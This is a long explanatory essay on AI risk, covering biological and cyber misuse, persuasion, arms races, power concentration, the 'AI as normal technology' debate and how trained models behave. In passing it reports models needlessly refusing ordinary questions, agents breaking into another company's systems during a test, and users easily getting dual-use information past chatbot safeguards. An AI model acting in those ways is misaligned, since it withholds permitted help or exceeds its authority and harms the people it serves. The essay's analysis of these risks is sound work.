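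A common explanation for the gap between the computer and the laboratory is *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people acquire by doing something and can't easily write down. This fits the finding that participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single LLM. But in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in the participants' conversations that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. They contrast a mid-2025 model that recommended the wrong DNA fragments with a 2026 model that recommended the right ones.

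This matters because better models can fix bad advice much more easily than clumsiness. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) also argue, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. In the trial, more than half of the people without AI learned to grow human cells with no teacher, which supports their argument. We would need another trial, with newer models, to find out how many more people would now finish the sequence.

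Experts may be a greater worry than novices. AI amplifies existing expertise, says Filippa Lentzos, a security researcher at King's College London, in Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian account of reporting by *The Guardian*. The article also describes five cases, which Anthropic reported in September 2026, of researchers who tried to use its chatbot for potentially dangerous work. In one case, they planned mutations that could help a bird flu virus spread among mammals. Legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so it is hard for a chatbot or a police officer to judge a researcher's intent from the request alone.

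Many existing remedies work regardless of where the attacker got the advice. A company that makes DNA to order can screen the order whether the customer learned from a textbook, a colleague or a chatbot. The United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a *Science* article listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. The research organisation RAND recommends restricting access, screening materials, detecting misuse, and deterring and responding to attacks, because no single safeguard is enough, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Chatbots' refusals are a newer safeguard and so far a weak one. About 90 percent of participants in Zhang and colleagues' study reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

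Screening could also fail because the software largely compares an order with known dangerous sequences, so a new design that resembles none of them might pass. Hindustan Times reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI models trained on genomes to design 16 working viruses that infect and kill bacteria. If someone could use AI to design a virus that infects people and passes screening, that would defeat a safeguard that still works when the help comes from textbooks or most colleagues. This part of the biological worry has the strongest case for being specific to AI, and it concerns experts with specialised models more than amateurs with chatbots.

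### Cybercrime

For cybercrime, the closest counterpart to AI is ordinary software, which let criminals copy the skill of expert hackers long before they had chatbots. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded a ransom. Its makers used an attack method leaked from the US National Security Agency, so they benefited from the work of some highly skilled hackers without having to hire them.

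But they could copy only what somebody had already written. AI can also help with work specific to one victim, such as finding a flaw in a hospital's booking system or writing a believable email to its accountant. The remedies are the same as before. The hospital fixes the flaw, keeps backups and requires a second person to approve large payments. It can also use AI to look for flaws before a criminal does.

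Delays in installing security fixes may cause more trouble than AI's capabilities. About two months before the WannaCry attack, Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it exploited, but many victims had not installed it. If AI let criminals work out an attack within hours of seeing a fix, a hospital that took three weeks to test each update would be exposed for nearly all of that time, however good the fix was. Faster updating would help, and it is tedious, expensive work that hospitals should have been doing even without AI.

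AI could also reduce the number of people needed to run a fraud. In 2023 the United Nations human rights office estimated that gangs might be holding at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia and forcing them to run online scams. A gang that used AI to talk to its targets would force fewer people to work, but it would also have no crowded compound for the police to find. Police could still follow the money, because the gang has to collect it somehow.

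### Mass persuasion

An AI system can hold a different conversation with each of a million people. Broadcasters can reach millions but must tell them all the same thing, while a canvasser can adapt to each person but can visit only a few homes in an evening.

AI may also be better than people at persuasion. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The donation result is more telling, since agreeing with a debater costs nothing.

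Threefold effectiveness isn't a new kind of power, because a rich campaign could always hire more canvassers. The price of each conversation matters more. If a canvasser has 20 proper conversations in an evening, a million conversations take 50,000 evenings. A cause that hardly anyone believes in will struggle to find enough volunteers and will have to pay strangers instead. The need for willing helpers roughly limits unpopular causes, and AI could remove that limit.

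But rival campaigns can buy the same systems, and their efforts may partly cancel out. People also have to agree to a conversation before anyone can persuade them, and they may learn to ignore chatbots as they learned to ignore junk mail. Not all persuasion is harmful, either. A charity that raises more money for vaccines has presumably done some good.

Laws against fraud apply whether a person or a chatbot tells the lie, and a law that makes advertisers name their sponsor could cover chatbots too. These laws are harder to enforce on private conversations. Opponents can't answer a million different messages the way they can answer a poster, because they never see them. Canvassing has also always been fairly private, but if a party told thousands of canvassers to lie, one of them would probably tell a newspaper.

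### Arms races

Competition can lead AI developers to neglect safety, just as it can lead aircraft makers to neglect testing. Vold and Harris describe a case from Bostrom in which a developer can add the necessary safety controls only when its system is nearly finished. If adding them takes six months, a developer with a two-year lead can stop and do the work, but one with a one-month lead will fall behind if it does. The same problem arises if the controls make the finished system slower or less capable. The argument applies to any technology for which safety takes time and the winner gains a great deal.

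AI might also upset nuclear deterrence, which works only if each side expects that the other could strike back after an attack. Submarines make this possible because they are hard to find. Vold and Harris discuss the possibility that AI-enabled surveillance and underwater vehicles could track them. A country that feared losing its submarines this way could have a reason to fire first in a crisis, even if no such tracking system existed.

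A false belief about a rival's technology has contributed to an arms race before. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. American satellite photographs in 1961 showed that the Soviets had only a handful. By then, the supposed missile gap had helped to justify a large American build-up.

Satellites can count missiles, but a similar check would work badly for AI. They can photograph a data centre, but they can't show whether its computers are guiding weapons or recommending products. Inspectors could count the chips, which is the nearest equivalent to weighing plutonium. But developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips, so a strict limit might become loose within a year.

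Verifying an AI agreement would be hard because harmless and dangerous work can look alike. Diplomats have known about this problem for half a century from biological weapons, which are a closer comparison here than nuclear ones. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, has no system of inspections, because a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and secretly ran an enormous weapons programme anyway.

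Other remedies carry over better. Governments can talk during a crisis, tell each other about accidents and agree to keep people in charge of nuclear launches. They can also be careful about how they describe the competition. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen warn that belief in a contest with China could discourage cooperation and safety precautions, whether or not it is justified.

### Concentration of power

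AI could increase the power of companies over governments, and of governments over citizens. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen illustrate the first possibility with Google's parent company, Alphabet, whose annual revenue of $183 billion would have placed it 54th among countries by gross domestic product (GDP). This popular comparison overstates Alphabet's size, because a company's revenue includes money it pays to suppliers, while GDP counts only the value a country adds.

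Their better example is from Australia, which proposed in February 2021 to make large platforms pay for the news they carried. Facebook restricted Australian news on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine, before they reached an agreement. A company that supplied the AI on which hospitals, banks and ministries depended could make a more serious threat.

Even so, governments have dealt with more powerful companies. In the early nineteenth century the British East India Company ruled much of India and had an army of about 260,000 men. Parliament began to regulate it in 1773 but did not take over its territories until 1858. So legal remedies against overpowerful companies, including competition law and public ownership, do work, but they can be very slow.

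The power of governments over citizens raises a harder problem. In 1989 the East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees for a population of 16 million, plus many informers. Cameras and software can now do much of this surveillance with far fewer people. Courts, elections and laws against mass surveillance can restrain a government that uses AI just as they restrain one that uses informers, if the government obeys them.

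People whose government doesn't obey them have had another protection, because rulers need helpers and the helpers can refuse. On October 9, 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. Armed police and soldiers were waiting, but they did not shoot. If software had identified the marchers and drones had carried the guns, fewer people would have had the chance to hold back.

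Rulers have reduced their dependence on citizens before, by selling oil instead of collecting taxes, or by hiring foreign soldiers. But they have still needed engineers, clerks and guards. The more of this work AI does, the smaller the group that can control a country against everyone else's wishes. This could happen even if the AI were perfectly obedient, and its obedience would be part of the problem.

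### When a difference of degree is enough

In each of these cases AI mostly makes something cheaper, faster or less dependent on other people.

| Worry | Closest counterpart | What AI changes in degree | Remedies that carry over | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | A trained colleague | Makes expert advice easier to get | Screening DNA orders; laboratory oversight | New designs may match no known sequence |
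| Cybercrime | Copied attack tools; scam compounds | Reduces the skill and labour per attack | Software fixes; backups; payment checks | People install fixes slowly |
| Mass persuasion | Canvassers and advertisers | Lowers the price of a personal conversation | Fraud law; naming the sponsor | Outsiders can't see the conversations |
| Arms races | Nuclear and biological weapons | Makes a rival's strength harder to judge | Crisis talks; shared safety rules | Inspectors can't easily measure capability |
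| Concentration of power | Monopolies and police states | Reduces the number of helpers needed | Competition law; courts; limits on surveillance | Fewer people are in a position to refuse |

The best argument against treating AI separately is that a remedy aimed at the harm stops more people than one aimed at a single tool. A rule on DNA orders applies to an amateur with a chatbot and to a resentful scientist who has never used one. A rule on chatbots misses the scientist, may not stop the amateur, who may find another chatbot, and hinders students and doctors who ask similar questions for good reasons.

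Defenders of this view can add that attackers usually lack more than advice. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future repeat of the laboratory trial in which LLMs made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. These are only judgements, but it makes sense that the likelihood of an outbreak would rise less than novices' success in the laboratory.

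The best argument for treating AI separately is that some protections work only while few people have a dangerous skill. Suppose 1,000 people would like to release a dangerous virus and one of them knows how. The police may be able to watch that person. If AI makes the skill 1.4 times as common, they still have only one or two people to watch. If AI gives the skill to half the group, they have 500, which is too many to watch. The threat is the same in kind, but the protection no longer works. A small chance of disaster from each of those people can then add up to a large one, as the earlier calculation about many actors showed.

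How much easier access to expertise matters depends on what else an attacker needs. It changes rather little for nuclear bombs, because the materials are so scarce. Someone making a biological virus needs materials too, but these are easier to get. A computer criminal needs only a laptop, so we should expect cybercrime to be where the scarcity of skill has protected people most and where wider access to it will do the most damage.

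Governments may also have a practical reason to regulate AI even where the problem isn't specific to it. Many countries restrict the sale of ammonium nitrate fertiliser because bombers use it and the shop is a convenient place to stop them. Similarly, a company that runs a powerful AI model can watch for attempts to use it for biological weapons, computer attacks and fraud at the same time. This works only while the most capable models stay on the company's own computers. Once people can download an equally capable model and stop it from refusing harmful requests, a company that sells DNA is in a better position to prevent a biological attack than the company that made the model.

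## Will AI spread through society as earlier technologies did?

If AI mostly makes old dangers easier to cause or larger, the speed of the change matters. A town can lose a thousand clerical jobs over thirty years without much trouble, because most of the clerks will retire and fewer young people will train to replace them. If the same jobs disappeared in one winter, a thousand clerks would be out of work at once.

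Economists call the spread of a technology into actual use its *diffusion*. General-purpose technologies such as steam power and electricity took decades to spread. They keep improving for a long time, and they lead their users to invent further things. (The engineers who built the first electric motors were not planning the supermarket freezer.)

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread, as earlier technologies did. *AI as Normal Technology*, which they published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, has become the best-known argument against treating AI as an exception.

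### What "normal" means

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI is a normal technology combines a description, a prediction and a recommendation. They see today's AI as a tool that people control, expect it to remain one even when it is far more advanced, and think governments can handle it without drastic new measures. You can accept the description without the prediction. For example, many people use a chatbot only to tidy up their emails but are nervous about how AI will develop over the next ten years.

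Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can have enormous effects. Those effects can also be unpredictable, as they explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025). Nobody could have predicted from a car's engine how cars would change cities, and chatbots have already surprised most observers by becoming companions and feeding some users' delusions. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but it would not have made clear that they were arguing against exceptionalism, the view that AI needs concepts, institutions or laws that other technologies do not.

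Their argument also doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. They expect AI's effects to come slowly even if its abilities improve quickly, so they don't think a disappointing or impressive new model should change anyone's mind. They therefore found it strange that interest in their argument jumped in August 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-5 model disappointed many people.

Their reason is that a new ability has to pass through several stages before it changes much. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, illustrates the stages with a law firm, but they apply equally well to a factory.

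| Stage | In a factory | In a law firm | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Engineers build a working electric motor | Researchers train a better language model | Research |
| Innovation | A manufacturer designs a motor for sewing machines | A company turns the model into a legal research tool | Making the product reliable |
| Adoption | A clothing factory buys the motors | Lawyers start using the tool | Cost, habit and training |
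| Diffusion | Most factories reorganise around electric power | Most firms change how they staff, check and bill for their work | Old buildings, contracts and regulations |

Faster progress in AI research directly shortens only the first stage.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people who worry about superintelligence should measure power, the ability to change one's surroundings, instead of intelligence. A surgeon today saves far more patients than a surgeon in 1800 because she has anaesthetics, antibiotics and a hospital, not because she was born cleverer. Similarly, a brilliant AI system with no laboratory, no bank account and nobody obliged to take its advice has little power, and people can decide how much more to give it.

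AI also adds to the abilities of the people it competes with. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI systems have since beaten professional canvassers at raising donations. This doesn't refute the prediction about persuasion, because a donor who likes the charity isn't acting against her own interests.

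*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) repeats their advice that governments invest in *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. When worms began to spread across the internet, software companies paid people to report flaws, tested programs automatically and got better at sending out fixes. Governments did not ration computers. One of the companies' tools was the fuzzer, a program that feeds strange inputs to other programs until something breaks. Fuzzers have for years found far more flaws than any person could, and anyone can download one, yet they became mainly a tool for defenders.

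Like the screening of DNA orders, resilience works whether or not an attacker used AI. But it takes a lot of dull work by many agencies, which Kapoor and Narayanan admit the US government isn't good at. It also assumes that there will be survivors to recover. A country can recover from a computer worm, but resilience would help much less against the catastrophes Bostrom had in mind.

### Rebuilding the factory

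The best-known evidence that useful technologies raise productivity slowly comes from electricity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that you could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Three years later, in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David pointed out that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about dynamos, which generate electric current.

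Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882. In 1899 electricity still drove less than 5 percent of the machinery in American factories, according to *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, Buteau's summary of David's paper. Electrifying the factories took about forty years, and the big rise in productivity came only between 1919 and 1929.

Factory buildings caused much of the delay. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a shaft under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The owner had to put each machine where a belt from the shaft could reach it. The whole shaft turned even if only one lathe was running, and a single repair could stop every machine. Factories often had several floors to keep the machines close to the engine, and heavy beams to hold up the shafts.

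Many factory owners electrified by replacing the steam engine with one large electric motor. They kept the shafts and belts, so they gained little beyond saving some coal. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own small motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, move them when the product changed, and repair one while the others kept running. With no shafts to support, they could also put up lighter, single-story buildings with windows in the roof.

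But few people will demolish a sound factory just because a better layout exists. Industries that were building new plants anyway switched first, while others waited for their old plants to wear out. Engineers and architects had to learn how to design the new kind of factory, and electricity had to become cheaper. Manufacturing productivity growth accelerated in the 1920s, after all this had happened, and David estimated that the spread of electric motors could account for about half of the acceleration.

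Other technologies have followed a similar course. The International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2025) notes that steam power required people to move into factories and computers required firms to reorganise their offices. The economist Brad DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, puts the computer-driven productivity surge in the late 1990s, about a decade after Solow complained that he couldn't find it.

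This precedent is more a reason to wait for evidence than to expect large gains from AI, because today's statistics can look the same whether a technology will transform the economy in thirty years or never will. Several years before ChatGPT, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson asked in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* why AI was improving so fast while productivity growth had fallen by half or more. They thought the main explanation was a delay before new technology raises productivity, but the figures they had could not prove it.

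AI also has an advantage over the dynamo because it runs on computers and phones that people already own. A law firm can change how it bills clients without rebuilding its offices, but it may not want to, or its regulator may not let it. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious.

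### How fast is AI spreading?

ChatGPT reached about 100 million users within two months of its release in November 2022, and people often cite this as proof that AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that it apparently had only about 200 million a year later, and that the mobile game Pokémon Go grew at least as fast at first. They also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can deploy a new ability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but we can't infer from this how many of them use it, or for what.

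ChatGPT kept growing beyond its curious early users. In October 2025 OpenAI said that 800 million people were using it every week, roughly a tenth of the world's population. That figure presumably includes some people who asked it only one simple question that week.

Narayanan and Kapoor found that fewer than 1 percent of users tried ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, on any given day, though the models had been available for almost a year before GPT-5. GPT-5 then began choosing the model for users. Within days, daily use of thinking models among non-paying users rose from below 1 percent to 7 percent, according to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Habit had held people back, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but OpenAI overcame much of it with a software update.

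Businesses have adopted AI more slowly. In US Census Bureau surveys, about 18 percent of firms were using AI in November 2025 and 22 percent in July 2026. If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would reach half of all firms in 2031. That would be faster than the spread of electric motors, which took about two decades after 1899 to go from less than 5 percent of factory power to half.

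The comparison overstates AI's spread, though, because a firm can count as a user if one employee drafts letters with a chatbot, whereas the figure for motors measures how much of the work they did. The nearest equivalent for AI is its share of working time. According to Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. Both numbers have probably risen since.

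Software should be the easiest case, because many programmers adopted AI early and using it doesn't require rebuilding a factory. In September 2026, MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180 percent. But software releases rose by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match.

For example, suppose a software release takes 100 hours of work. Programmers spend 40 of them writing code and 60 deciding what to build, testing it and fixing problems. If AI makes writing code three times as fast, those 40 hours shrink to about 13, and the release takes about 73. The team can then produce about 36 percent more releases in the same time. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the team could produce only 67 percent more, because the other 60 hours would remain.

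The flat downloads also suggest that people may not want much more software than they already have, a limit AI can't remove by writing code faster. But the team's own working time would no longer limit its releases if AI took over the other 60 hours as well.

### Who sets the pace?

Narayanan and Kapoor based part of their argument on software that courts, insurers and hospitals use to make predictions about individuals. Most of it relies on decades-old statistical methods, and they think safety is a major reason. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well when its maker, Epic, tested it, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of the cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to be slow to buy similar tools.

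The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), argues that this evidence comes from the most cautious users and that the most aggressive users will set the pace. In July 2025, for example, Elon Musk's company xAI updated Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, and Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. xAI briefly took it offline and then put it back, and millions of people kept asking it questions.

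Some doctors have also used AI before their hospitals bought it, and this use would not appear in hospital purchasing records. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent a year before. These figures measure different things, and many doctors may do something in between, such as asking whether a treatment plan has any obvious faults.

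The boldest users of AI determine how quickly some of its effects arrive, but not others. A reckless company can fill a social network with abuse by itself, but raising productivity across a whole economy also requires florists and car makers to change how they work.

The AI Futures Project is mostly concerned with effects that require only a few organisations to adopt AI, namely AI companies, governments and armed forces. In a survey it cites, 51 percent of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. Hours of use are a poor measure of these effects, since an official could get an entire tariff policy from a chatbot in one sitting. The group suspects that one did, which the US government denied. The AI companies matter most in its forecast, because they could use AI to improve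 AI without waiting for customers or regulators. Whether that would work is a separate question from how fast other businesses adopt AI.

The two sides also disagree about how much AI has to learn outside the laboratory. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, which Narayanan and Kapoor attribute to safety, since developers could deploy the cars only gradually. The AI Futures Project replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so what really held AI back was needing far more examples, and this could improve. The teenager's sixteen years of practice at seeing and moving weaken the comparison, but the reply does show that development doesn't have to take two decades.

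Some delays would remain even for a very intelligent machine. The policy analyst Dean Ball (2026), in *2023*, strongly suspects that people will build machines more intelligent than themselves within the next decade. But he imagines a dry planet that is about to get rain, and doubts that any intelligence could work out exactly where its rivers would run fifty years later any faster than by watching them form. Similarly, if we want to know whether a drug still works after five years, somebody has to take it for five years. Ball's argument is useful to Narayanan and Kapoor because it holds even if AI becomes very intelligent.

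### What the rivals agree on

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until somebody builds strong artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that learn, adapt, work on their own and cooperate at least as well as the best humans, and that do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. Until then, they expected, people will probably be able to move to another task whenever AI takes one over.

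They also agreed that if companies build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the result won't be normal at all. It would be better than people at the new tasks as well as the old ones, so programmers who had lost the 40 hours of writing could not move to the other 60.

They disagree about whether this will happen soon. At the time of the statement, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median estimates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build it in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from use in the real world, which limits how fast it can improve. They accept that if companies develop and deploy it within a decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful.

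The AI Futures side and Narayanan and Kapoor both thought AI could beat human experts on the main existing tests by 2027 or 2028, so high scores on those tests won't show which side is right. Both also said they would not be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. But the AI Futures side thinks high scores on some tests are important evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform AI at many jobs for at least fifty years.

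The agreement is sensible, but it treats AI as a normal technology only until AI gains certain abilities. Nobody in 1900 needed to put such a condition on electricity, because a dynamo could not learn to manage a factory.

### The trouble with the word

Ball objects that no general-purpose technology has been normal, because each one transformed human life in its own way. He thinks Narayanan and Kapoor would largely agree. He takes them to mean that AI will follow a wild but familiar pattern of invention and gradual spread, over which people have some influence.

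That pattern includes terrible harms. The journalist Derek Thompson lists what Narayanan and Kapoor count as historically normal, including financial bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs and an early period of "safety chaos" before regulations catch up. One of the examples is coal mining, where accidents killed more than 3,000 people in the United States in 1907 alone.

Most readers probably take "normal technology" to mean something milder than Narayanan and Kapoor intend. In *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a discussion on the EA Forum, one contributor wrote that the phrase brings to mind smartphones, apps and autocorrect. Narayanan and Kapoor are partly responsible for this reading, since they chose the word "normal".

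Audrey Watters, who writes about education and technology, objects to the phrase "normal technology" for a different reason. In her November 2026 talk, *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026), she described it as yet another story in which technology inevitably advances in one direction and people call the result progress. She thinks this story hides who chooses the direction and whose interests they serve. In her view, predictions of AI doom have the same fault because they also leave people with nothing to decide.

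The charge of inevitability is partly unfair, because Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that technology determines its own future. But Watters draws on the historian David Noble, whose work shows what a diffusion curve can leave out. In *Forces of Production* (1984), Noble described two ways of automating machine tools after the Second World War. A factory could record a skilled machinist's movements and play them back, or have engineers write the instructions in an office. American industry mostly took up the second method, and Noble argued that managers liked it partly because it moved control away from the shop floor. The choice of method would have made a great difference to the machinists, but a graph of the spread of automatic machine tools could look much the same either way.

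### How much time, and for whom?

When a technology spreads slowly, people have time to see its effects before it is widely used, though some have less time than others. The delay eases Collingridge's dilemma, since a country can correct a mistake more easily when a fifth of its firms have made it than when all of them have.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their argument from slow diffusion covers jobs and the economy but not misuse. An attacker can start using a new model the day it comes out, because he has no committee to persuade or staff to retrain. A hospital's slow adoption of AI protects its clerks' jobs, but it also leaves its computers exposed to him, since the hospital may need a year to approve the software that would protect them.

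A technology can also cause harm before it spreads. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems during a test, Narayanan and Kapoor said they had paid too little attention to risks that arise before release. They also said they had relied too much on companies to take basic precautions and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. They stood by their broader account of how AI affects society, and still expected dangerous behaviour to become obvious while it is far from causing serious harm.

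How fast AI spreads doesn't show whether it poses a new kind of problem. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens grants that diffusion is slow, especially where safety matters, but still thinks Narayanan and Kapoor understate what AI will do. These positions are compatible. Nuclear weapons pose a different kind of problem from ordinary bombs, even though very few states have acquired them in eighty years. Pokémon Go, a mobile game, spread as fast as ChatGPT without posing a new kind of problem.

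Thompson accepts the argument about jobs but thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because it develops abilities that even its developers don't know about. If he is right, more time will help only if somebody uses it to discover those abilities. Forty years was enough to electrify factories partly because engineers already understood the motors.

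## What changes when behaviour is learned instead of designed?

Engineers who built electric motors chose where every coil went and could explain what it was for. Developers of a modern AI system decide how it learns and what it learns from, and then a computer sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the system does. Spam filters illustrate the difference well because people have built them both ways.

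### Two ways to catch spam

Suppose a programmer writes a rule that sends an email to the spam folder if it contains the word "prize" and the sender isn't in the address book. Anyone who reads the rule can work out what it will do to a given email, and can change the rule.

A developer can instead train the filter, starting with thousands of emails that people have already sorted. The filter has a number, called a *weight*, for every word, and in the simplest version all the weights start at zero. The filter adds up the weights of the words in an email, and the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns the total, s, into a probability that the email is spam. The probability is 50 percent when s is zero and approaches 100 percent as s grows. After each email, the computer compares the probability with the right answer and moves the weight of every word in the email by, say, a tenth of the error.

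The first email is "Free prize inside", which is spam. All the weights are zero, so the filter gives it a 50 percent chance of being spam. The error is 0.5, and the weight of each of the three words rises by 0.05. The next email, "Free on Friday?", is from a friend. Because "free" now has a small positive weight, the filter gives this email a 51 percent chance of being spam. The correct answer was zero, so the weight of each word falls by about 0.05. "Free" is back to about zero, and "Friday" is slightly below zero. After a few thousand emails, "prize" will probably have a large positive weight, although nobody has written a rule about prizes.

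Large language models learn by the same kind of repeated adjustment. They first train to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text, and the error is larger when the model gave less probability to the word that came next. Developers then *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as good answers to users' questions. They may also use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores each attempt, and the computer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Meta's Llama 3.3 has 70 billion weights. None of them is dedicated to the word "prize", and a single weight may affect how the model handles both prizes and prime numbers.

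| What the developer wants to do | Hand-written rule | Small trained filter | Large language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect it | Read the line | Read each word's weight | Print billions of numbers that mean little one by one |
| Predict what it will do | Follow the rule on paper | Add up the weights | Mostly run it and see |
| Repair it | Edit the line | Change a weight or add examples | Train it further, then test it again |

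Learning alone therefore doesn't make a system hard to understand. The developer of a small spam filter may notice that "Nigeria" has too high a weight before any legitimate senders complain. Systems become hard to understand as they grow. This is also true of hand-written programs, but their programmers had a reason for each line and can sometimes remember it.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

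Developers usually test a trained model on examples they kept out of its training. If a filter correctly sorts 98 percent of emails it has never processed, it has learned something more general than a list of old emails. But many different filters could get the same 98 percent.

Suppose "prize" and "winner" always appear together in the training emails. A filter could give them weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2, and the total would always be 2. Each adjustment in training changes both weights by the same amount, so any initial difference between them remains and determines which filter results. Developers of large models start with random weights instead of zeros, so the result depends on chance. If a school then emails parents an invitation to its prize-giving, the first filter would count "prize" heavily against the email and the third would ignore the word.

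D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called this problem *underspecification*, meaning that the training and testing procedure could return many models that do equally well on the usual test. For image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, they trained models that differed only in arbitrary details, such as the random seed, which sets the chance events in training. The models scored about the same on the ordinary test, but in all four fields they performed differently on stress tests, which might alter the images or compare results for different groups of people.

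Bad training data can't explain that result by itself, because it would give all the models the same fault. For example, D'Amour and colleagues describe a system for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Any model that learned well from those photographs would have used the ink. The developers needed different photographs to fix this, but retraining with a different random seed may be enough to fix an underspecified spam filter, if its owner has a way to tell which seed works.

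Language models vary with the seed too. To study this, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, released 45 new training runs of small language models, covering nine new seeds at each of five sizes. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that only the larger models they studied grew more alike late in training. The models' predictions agreed more on common words and grammatical ones like "the" than on the rarer words that carry most of the meaning. Greater size may therefore reduce the variation, but training a very large model is so expensive that a company is unlikely to repeat it with several seeds to check.

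Employers have long known that people who do equally well on a test can behave differently afterwards. Two drivers with the same score on a theory test may drive very differently on an icy road. Similarly, two hand-written programs can pass the same tests and differ on the next input. But an employer can ask for references and put the driver on probation, and a programmer can read both programs. With a large model, people mostly have to rely on more testing, and they have to think of a situation before they can test it.

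### How opaque are these systems?

The developer of a large model can look at every number inside it, so the term "black box", which people often use for these models, is misleading. But developers can't tell much about why a model behaves as it does from the numbers alone. Examining the training data can be more useful.

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 model "Is 5+8=13?" It answered, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." When a user told the larger Opus 4.5 that he had accidentally locked his son in a room, it could treat the message as a riddle and answer that the boy was a donkey. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 turned advice on what to do in different weather into a computer program, apparently because the word "if" kept appearing.

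They think these mistakes come from how developers assemble training data. One team collects examples of correcting users and another collects examples of writing code. Each set shows the model how to do something but rarely shows exactly when to do it, so the model may learn to rely on incidental wording. They tested this explanation on Tülu 3, a model whose developers had published all its training data. They could often trace a mistake to a set of examples, and the cause was frequently simple, such as a pattern in the data that nobody had noticed.

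Sometimes nobody knows why a model did something only because nobody has looked. But outsiders can't look if a company keeps its data private, and even the company has to notice the mistake first. Murray and colleagues used an automated search that kept refining its questions until the models failed. In the search for needless refusals, three of the models from Anthropic and OpenAI needlessly refused all 75 final questions. Because the search was designed to find failures, this result shows that they are easy to find, but not how often ordinary users meet them.

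### Bad code and bad advice

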